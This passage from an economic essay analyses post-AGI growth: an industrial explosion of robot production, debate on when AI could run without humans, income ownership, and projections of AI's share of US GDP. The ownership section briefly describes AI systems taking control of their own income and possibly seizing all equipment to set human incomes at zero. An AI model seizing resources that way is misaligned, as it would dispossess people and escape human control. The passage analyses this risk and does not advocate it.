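AI first directs human workers, for example by advising each one through cameras and microphones. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that individual workers could become about twice as productive and firms three times as productive, while people leaving office jobs could double the manual workforce, which together would raise physical output about tenfold. The estimate doesn't include the extra machines, materials and power those workers would need. In Binder's transition, energy output takes more than six years to quadruple, so a quick tenfold rise in physical output looks unlikely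 unless AI also greatly reduces the energy and equipment needed.

Robots then replace the workers and begin to make more robots. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the initial doubling time in two ways:

- American manufacturers produce value added worth about half of their physical capital each year, which suggests a doubling time of two years. Running factories day and night and managing them better could reduce it to a year or less.
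- A robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 of work a year would pay for itself in five months. Building new factories in a hurry would raise this to between one and two years, and cheap AI designers and managers could bring it back to about one.

The agreement with Binder is not independent confirmation, since Davidson and Hadshar credit him and a colleague with suggesting the first method.

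They expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before technology improves enough to double the robots' growth rate. If this takes three doublings each time, and the first three take a year each, the next three take 18 months in total and the three after that take nine months. The number of robots then grows 512-fold in just over five years.

In the last stage, very small machines build things almost atom by atom. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that the doubling time could eventually fall to days or weeks, because fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. These animals show that complex things can reproduce that fast, but not that anything able to make steel or chips could.

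### What the estimates assume

These results all assume full automation, rather than predict it, and calculate how fast physical production could then grow. Vasco Grilo reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder about the series, and commented that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little information about how likely it is.

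Binder argues that economists who forecast slow growth are in effect forecasting that full automation will not happen. This is too strong if they are forecasting GDP, because Binder measures physical output. Falling prices could hold down the money value of machine-made goods, as they did for computer chips, and people might spend most of their extra income on services they want other people to provide.

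Someone must also want the output. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical production, or between three and four doublings. Growth could continue after that if people wanted new kinds of goods, or if countries kept building factories to stay ahead of rivals. Governments could also restrict the robots, but Binder doubts that every government would while the profits were so large.

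Binder calculates that even if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, because people freed from the other 19 tasks could move into the remaining one. At one doubling a year, that would take a little over four years. The calculation assumes that displaced workers are willing and able to do the remaining work, wherever it is. Jones and Tonetti's formula gives only a 3.6-fold rise in a similar case because it keeps the labour in the remaining tasks constant.

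### Whether AI could do without people

In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree about when AI systems could pass a stricter test, which is to keep running and increase their numbers if every human died. Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, thinks this is more likely than not within 10 years. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, puts the chance below 10 per cent within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

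Lee doubts that current robots have good enough hands. Human hands can feel an object and apply exactly the right force, which is harder for robots than dancing. Cotra thinks robots' control is a bigger problem than their bodies, as it once was for self-driving cars. The interviewer, Clara Collier, adds that other sensors might make up for a poor sense of touch. Binder points out that amputees have farmed and welded with two-pronged metal hooks that can't feel anything. Lee accepts that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks, perhaps after people redesigned machines with bigger knobs. Clumsy hands would make automation more expensive but are unlikely to prevent it.

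Repair is a stronger objection. A human body can work for decades and heals small injuries, but a robot may have to go back to the factory when a motor in its elbow wears out. Lee cites the company Starship. Six years before the interview, its simple delivery robots seemed ready to spread everywhere, but they still hadn't done so. Cotra suggests extrapolating production once capable robots are doubling every year. Lee agrees that costs would then fall predictably, but doesn't agree that the robots would become durable. At $30 an hour, a robot working continuously does about $5,000 of work in a week, so weekly repairs would have to cost much less than that. Cotra also thinks AI might develop machines that borrow from biology, which Lee expects would take decades.

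They also disagree about knowledge that workers have never written down. If everyone in the chip industry disappeared, Lee thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants, even with all the machines and textbooks. Cotra replies that chipmakers will have good commercial reasons to train AI on this work while the experts are still there, and that more capable AI could learn the rest by trial and error. Lee questions how much a plant would gain by replacing its workers, since it has probably automated most routine work already. Cotra and Collier answer that the larger gain would come from building more plants, since a shortage of trained people now limits how many can be built. Lee's thought experiment is most worrying if automation comes suddenly, because firms would then have less time to record what their workers know.

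The hardest remaining tasks may be scattered around the world. Someone has to replace cables on telephone poles, work in crawl spaces and do whatever a machine can't at a mine in Chile. Lee argues that even if robots did 99 per cent of each job, millions of people might still have to be in the right places. This weakens Binder's calculation, which treats displaced workers as a single pool. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to learn many such tasks at about the same time, much as language models learned programming, conversation and essay writing together.

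Binder's growth rates don't require AI to pass Cotra's test, because a machine economy could grow very fast and still employ many people. Lee thinks AI could run a society of people wearing cameras and earpieces at least a decade before robots could replace them, though he hopes nobody would accept this. He expects such a society would need tens of millions of people, while Cotra thinks a few thousand might be enough. Cotra guesses that keeping today's AI running takes tens of millions of people, and would like researchers to measure the number and track how fast it falls.

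### Who would own it

If machines did all the work, people's incomes would depend mainly on what they owned. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) models an economy where production needs both physical equipment and thinking, and either people or AI can do the thinking. If AI can do all the thinking and keeps improving, equipment such as robots and computers becomes the scarce input. Its owners' share of income rises towards 100 per cent, while the shares going to human work and AI software fall towards zero. If some essential thinking still requires people, human work keeps a lasting share.

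Growiec and colleagues then consider AI systems that control their own income. Companies might give them this control to compete better, or the systems might take it. People and AI would then both accumulate equipment, in what the paper calls a dual economy. The human part depends on human thinking and grows slowly, so its share of the whole economy tends to zero.

The human economy could still become much richer while its share of the total shrinks. Suppose equipment earns a continuous rate of 50 per cent a year, AI systems reinvest everything they earn, and people reinvest half. Human-owned equipment then grows at 25 per cent a year. If people own 99 per cent of all equipment at the start, their share falls to 50 per cent in about 18 years, but by then they own 99 times as much equipment as they did at the start. Their share falls only if they reinvest a smaller fraction of their earnings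 than AI does or use their equipment less productively.

An average could hide large differences between people. Growiec and colleagues cite an estimate that the Gini coefficient for American share ownership is above 0.9, on a scale where 0 means everyone owns the same amount and 1 means one person owns everything. They favour giving everyone a stake in the capital stock that the holder can't sell, or a basic income paid for by taxing capital.

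All of this assumes that AI systems respect people's property rights. Growiec and colleagues acknowledge that the two economies might conflict over land, energy and minerals. A sufficiently capable AI could then seize all the equipment and set human incomes at any level, possibly zero, and nothing in the model would prevent this.

People's claims would also depend on governments. Binder argues that governments have been accountable to citizens partly because they needed them as taxpayers and soldiers. A state that owned or taxed a machine economy would not need them as either, and could ignore them as some governments with large oil revenues already do. Human owners could therefore lose their property to other people even if AI systems never took any of it.

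## Projecting AI's share and telling a takeover from a boom

If AI is turning into a machine economy, its share of GDP should keep rising long past the point at which most young industries slow down. In the United States, that share was about 0.8 per cent in 2025. Its future size depends mainly on how long AI keeps growing faster than the rest of the economy and on what happens to AI prices.

### Three projections for the United States

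All three projections start from Korinek and McKelvey's estimate that AI's value added was $250.7 billion in 2025, up 144.6 per cent in money terms. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, put American GDP that year at about $30.5 trillion, which makes AI's output 0.83 per cent of the rest of the economy's. If the rest of the economy grows by 5 per cent a year in money terms, the growth gap is 0.85 a year.

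In the first case, both growth rates stay constant. AI then equals the rest of the economy after ln(1 / 0.0083) / 0.85 years, or about 5.7, which is early 2031 counting from mid-2025. This case assumes that chips, power, money and customers all keep up with that growth, and that AI's sales add to the output of other industries. If they replaced some of that output, the crossover would come a little sooner, but the economy as a whole would be smaller.

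In the second case, the growth gap halves every two years, as it might in a maturing industry. AI's growth falls from 145 per cent a year to 60 per cent after two years and 30 per cent after four. The share then levels off, because a gap that keeps halving adds up to a finite total:

final r = r₀ × e^(initial growth gap × halving time / ln 2)

With a halving time of two years, AI's output relative to the rest rises 11.5-fold and the share levels off at 8.7 per cent.

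In the third case, as happened with computer chips, AI's price falls about as fast as its volume grows, so its share stays at 0.8 per cent however much work it does.

| AI's share of American GDP | 2026 | 2028 | 2030 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant growth rates | 1.9% | 9.5% | 36% | approaches 100% |
| Growth gap halves every two years | 1.7% | 3.9% | 5.8% | 8.7% |
| Falling prices cancel rising volume | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.8% |

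The second result depends heavily on how long the growth gap takes to halve. If the gap halves every year, AI's share levels off at 2.7 per cent. If it halves every three years, the share reaches 24 per cent, and if every four years, 52 per cent. AI could therefore become half of the economy even if its growth slowed continuously, provided the gap took more than about 3.9 years to halve.

Small differences in price matter just as much in the third case. Based on Zhu's estimate of prices, the output of AI services roughly quadrupled in 2025 while their price fell by 40 per cent. The next table applies that growth in output to the whole sector and varies only the fall in price.

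| Yearly fall in AI's price | Yearly growth in money value | AI equals the rest of the economy |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 140% | after 5.8 years |
| 60% | 60% | after 11 years |
| 70% | 20% | after 36 years |
| 74% | 4% | never |

### What companies' investment plans imply

Wachter and Wachter estimate AI's future share from what companies are spending. Capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle was about $150 billion a year in 2022 and 2023. It reached $381 billion in 2025, and Wachter and Wachter expect $755 billion in 2026 and $1,090 billion in 2027. They calculate that AI must have become about 2.7 times as productive for this spending to earn a normal return.

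They then assume that AI has a 50 per cent chance of another jump of the same size in 2029, and the same chance again in 2030. This gives a 25 per cent chance of no further jump, a 50 per cent chance of one, and a 25 per cent chance of two. AI's share of the economy in 2030 ranges from 8 per cent with no further jump to 39 per cent with two, and total output is 5 to 58 percentage points higher than it would otherwise have been.

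The top of that range is close to the constant-growth projection for 2030, but the two shares measure different things. Wachter and Wachter's AI sector already made up 2.5 to 3.5 per cent of output before the boom, because they count all of the five companies' 2022 investment as AI investment. The 50 per cent chances are also an assumption, chosen to represent the greatest possible uncertainty.

The method measures what managers believe. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that managers may be wrong, as telecoms companies were in the late 1990s. Several companies may also be building for the same customers, each expecting to win them. But cautious managers might be investing too little.

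### Revenue of the leading AI companies

Revenue figures are available much sooner than estimates of value added. Companies often report a run rate, which is recent revenue extended to a full year. You and Bye (2026) added together the run rates of OpenAI and Anthropic in *An update on AI's most important number*, an August article for the research group Epoch AI. The total rose from $2.1 billion at the start of 2024 to $6.5 billion a year later, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. Technology companies with more than $1 billion in revenue very rarely double it in a year.

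The two companies have since diverged. Anthropic's revenue run rate reached $81 billion, according to *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026), although the company warned in its stock-market filing that growth might slow sharply. OpenAI's run rate was roughly $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and a fifth below the company's target, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026).

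The total is about $131 billion, 4.4 times the level at the start of the year. Growth in 2026 has nearly matched the 4.7-fold rise of 2025, but most of it came before August. The total has risen about 25 per cent since then, a pace of roughly one doubling a year.

Anthropic's growth also slowed in its quarterly accounts, from 144 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 to 47 per cent in the third. Third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, compared with $1.4 billion a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Growth of 47 per cent a quarter would still multiply revenue 4.7 times over a year.

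These figures can be misleading because a run rate can be based on a single good month and the companies count revenue differently. When a customer buys through a cloud provider, Anthropic records the full price as revenue, while OpenAI records only its share. OpenAI's stall may also reflect customers moving to rivals, which would be weak evidence about demand for AI in general. Revenue for the whole industry is a better guide, and it was nearly $200 billion a year in August, according to an estimate cited by You and Bye.

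### Extending the trend to the size of the world economy

If the leading AI companies' revenue kept tripling every year, it would match the size of the present world economy in about six years, according to a calculation by You and Bye. They use this calculation, which they call very naive, to show that either growth slows within six years or AI transforms the economy. They do not offer it as a forecast.

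Thomas Larsen, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, drew a stronger conclusion in early 2026. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year for three years and stood at about $10 billion. Larsen expected the leading AI company to be earning between $100 billion and $10 trillion a year at the point where losing AI would slow AI research more than losing the human researchers. If the tenfold trend continued, Anthropic would reach $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $10 trillion at the end of 2028. It was still close to this trend in November, with a run rate of $81 billion.

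Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the same group, has extrapolated the whole AI industry's revenue and found that it would make up most of the world economy by the early 2030s. Revenue is an appealing measure because customers pay only for what they find useful, whereas a developer can train a model to do well on a test. A company earning $10 trillion a year would also have to sell useful work to nearly every industry.

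Critics call this extrapolation circular. AI revenue can reach $10 trillion only if AI learns to do a large part of the world's work, so anyone who assumes that the trend will continue has assumed the conclusion. The same method would also show any company that grows faster than the economy eventually overtaking it. A sandwich chain with sales of $4 billion and growth of 15 per cent a year would pass the present size of the American economy in about 64 years.

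Unlike a sandwich chain, AI could in principle do most of what people are paid to do. That makes continued growth possible, but it gives no reason to expect any particular rate. The circularity objection therefore rules out using the distant end of the trend as evidence, but it doesn't apply to revenue that companies have already earned. Each year of rapid growth at a larger scale makes it less likely that AI is an ordinary product with a limited market.

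Kokotajlo also pointed out that Anthropic's computing power would only about triple in 2027, so for revenue to rise tenfold, the company would have to earn more than three times as much from each unit of computing. It could do that by moving chips from research to paying customers or by raising prices, but only for a while.

The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt dislikes the method but worked through a version of it in 2025. AI companies' US revenue was then perhaps $10 billion a year and tripling annually. Greenblatt assumed that AI adds ten dollars to GDP for every dollar of revenue, so revenue of $600 billion would correspond to a fifth of the economy. The trend reaches that level in 2029. If AI adds only three dollars, the date is about a year later.

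Greenblatt thought growth would probably slow before then. Technical progress could stall, investors could hold back, and chip factories could run out of spare capacity around 2029. Past growth might also have come from a few industries with limited demand. But better AI could bring in new customers faster than before. Greenblatt put the chance of reaching this level before 2030 at about 35 per cent. Revenue of $600 billion would be only about 2 per cent of American GDP, so this is a forecast of AI's effect on the economy rather than of a takeover by share.

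The slowdown may reflect growth that comes in bursts, as You and Bye suggest. OpenAI's revenue rose more than tenfold in 2023 after the launch of ChatGPT, then only threefold in 2024. AI agents that write software may have caused a similar burst in 2026. If so, growth will slow as programmers finish adopting them, unless AI becomes good enough at another large category of work. A long series of such bursts would look like smooth exponential growth over the long run, but nobody knows how many more there will be.

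### Four sectors that boomed and levelled off

Railways, electricity, computers and telecoms all grew much faster than the economy for a time, and none came close to taking it over. The table uses whichever measure best captures each boom, so the shares are only roughly comparable.

| Sector | Fast growth | Peak share | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| British railways | network grew about 20% a year, 1844–50 | investment was about 7% of GDP in 1847 | a financial crisis; companies had already built the best routes |
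| American electricity | output grew about 15% a year, 1902–12 | customers spent 3–4% of GDP on it in the early 1980s | dearer fuel after 1973; most homes and factories already had the equipment they wanted |
| American computers | spending grew over 30% a year in volume and about 10% in money, late 1990s | owners of computers received about 4.3% of business income | falling prices outweighed rising use |
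| American telecoms | equipment spending grew about 15% a year, 1995–2000 | investment was about 1.5% of GDP | companies laid more cable than customers needed |

A sector can keep growing after its investment boom ends. British railway investment collapsed after 1847 and many shareholders lost most of their money, but trains kept running on the new lines. Railway revenue grew for decades, reaching roughly 5 per cent of national income by about 1880. A crash in AI stocks or a fall in data-centre construction would therefore rule out the constant-growth projection for some years, but AI's share of the economy could still level off much higher than today's.

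Electricity also affected the economy far more than its share suggests. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) summarises estimates by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel that electricity added 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth in 1920s Europe, and that digital technology added 0.8 points in the United States around 2000. The gain from electricity took about 30 years to arrive. An industry with 3 per cent of GDP would have to outgrow the rest of the economy by more than 40 percentage points a year to add 1.3 points by itself, and electricity never grew that fast for long. Most of the gain must have come from the factories that used it. AI could raise growth in the same way while its own share levels off, so faster total growth alone would not show that a takeover had begun.

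People eventually wanted to buy little more from any of the four sectors at the going price. Whether this happens to AI depends on how much human work it can replace, which is why Korinek and McKelvey doubt that AI will follow the history of chips. AI has also grown far faster in money terms than any of the four did in the periods shown. Even if its growth gap halves every two years, its share would eventually reach 8.7 per cent, higher than any in the table. A forecaster who expects AI to end up like electricity or computers is therefore assuming that the gap will shrink faster than that.

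### Whether growth holds as the share rises

The three projections differ most clearly in how fast AI's value added grows in money terms, but one more year of data may not be enough to choose between them. In 2026, AI's value added grows by 145 per cent if rates stay constant and by 115 per cent if the gap halves every two years. The uncertainty about AI companies' profit margins is as large as that difference. The two projections are further apart in later years, at 145 and 74 per cent in 2027 and 145 and 50 per cent in 2028, so even a rough estimate could be enough to distinguish them.

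Investment gives an earlier hint. On Wachter and Wachter's figures, the five largest investors nearly double their capital spending in 2026 but raise it by only 44 per cent in 2027. AI's output could grow faster than this spending for a time, because it depends on the whole stock of chips and on better algorithms, but it could do so indefinitely only if each dollar of equipment earned more every year.

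### Whether sales pay for the expansion

A sector that is taking over should pay for a growing part of its expansion from its own sales. A boom that depends on outside finance ends when lenders and shareholders lose confidence, as the railway boom did.

Anthropic came close to breaking even in the third quarter of 2026. Nolan reports an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the second quarter, and attributes the loss mainly to expensive computing bought at short notice. A $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations also contributed. But the company has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate, so the commitments make sense only if sales keep growing quickly.

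OpenAI depends much more on investors. It lost $13.5 billion from operations in its latest reported quarter (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*). Forlini reports that the company expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and has had trouble raising $20 billion, even after lowering its target valuation. It still has about $130 billion, enough for nearly three years at that rate.

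Losses at this stage are weak evidence of a bubble, since a company that triples in size each year has to pay for next year's capacity out of this year's smaller revenue. The trend in the whole sector is more informative. In 2025, AI's value added was about two-thirds of the five largest investors' capital spending. If its growth rate holds, value added would reach $1.5 trillion in 2027, well above the $1.09 trillion those investors are expected to spend, not all of it on AI. If the growth gap instead halves every two years, value added would reach only about $940 billion, less than their expected spending.

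### Whether the supply chain needs less labour

AI's growth also depends on how much labour its suppliers need. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab tracks a measure that helps gauge this, the share of spending on a product that goes to owners of capital instead of workers along the whole supply chain. This share is the opposite of labour intensity. At 100 per cent, machines would make the product without any paid human labour.

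For electronics, this share was flat or falling slightly in July 2026. The highest share in any industry was also flat, and lower than it had been earlier in the century. So there is no sign yet of the change that a machine economy would require. Any future rise would need checking against hours worked, because high chip profits would also raise the share.

### Whether prices stop collapsing

Anthropic's accounts show that its revenue rose by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters of 2026, after price cuts and discounts reduced it by about $600 million. These reductions therefore cancelled roughly a tenth of the growth from other causes. In the third projection, price cuts would cancel nearly all the growth from other causes.

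But computing is still scarce, which helps AI companies hold their prices. Prices will be better evidence once the data centres now under construction open. If they hold up then, customers are probably comparing AI with the cost of employing people, whereas a collapse would mean that AI is following the path of computer chips.

### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

The economist William Nordhaus tried to answer a similar question before the present boom, in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015; final version 2021). He considered the idea that advances in computing will at some point make economic growth accelerate sharply and keep accelerating. He argued that this depends on how easily information can replace other inputs, and proposed tests of whether the economy was approaching that point.

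Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near, because productivity growth was slowing when it should have been speeding up. *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum post about the paper, takes "not near" to mean not before 2100. A commenter on the post counted seven tests, of which five failed and two pointed to a date more than a century away. Another reader objected that the method relied on a small amount of recent data. That is a serious weakness when the new sector is still too small to show up in such data.

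The Stanford Digital Economy Lab tracks three of the six signs that Nordhaus proposed. It dropped the other three because they were hard to measure or interpret.

| Sign proposed by Nordhaus | Newer evidence |
|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour | dropped, because reliable and timely estimates don't exist |
| Productivity growth rises | no break from recent levels by July 2026 |
| Capital's share of income rises | rising, but on an old trend |
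| Capital grows relative to output | dropped, because an automated economy might need less capital per unit of output |
| Information capital becomes a larger part of all capital | computing equipment's share is back to its level of the early 2000s; the share of software and research is rising on an old trend |
| Productivity gains that official figures miss become larger | dropped for now, because nobody publishes a regular series |

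The lab added other indicators, and in July 2026 it rated six of its twelve indicators neutral, four as mild evidence of a transformation (including real interest rates and electricity generation) and two as strong evidence. The two strong readings are less impressive than they sound, because the lab compares each indicator with a trend that it holds flat after 2010. A share that has only kept rising as it did before AI can therefore count as strong evidence.

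Some economists already see a change. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports the view that American productivity growth doubled in 2025 and that earlier investment in AI is starting to produce gains. This can be true even if the lab's reading stays neutral, because growth can double from a low rate and still be within its usual range.

Under the constant-growth projection, we will soon be able to tell a takeover from a boom. AI alone would add about 2.6 percentage points to nominal US GDP growth in 2027 and about 6 points in 2028. If GDP growth is still near its historical average by the end of 2028, either AI's growth has slowed or its sales are replacing other companies' output instead of adding to it.
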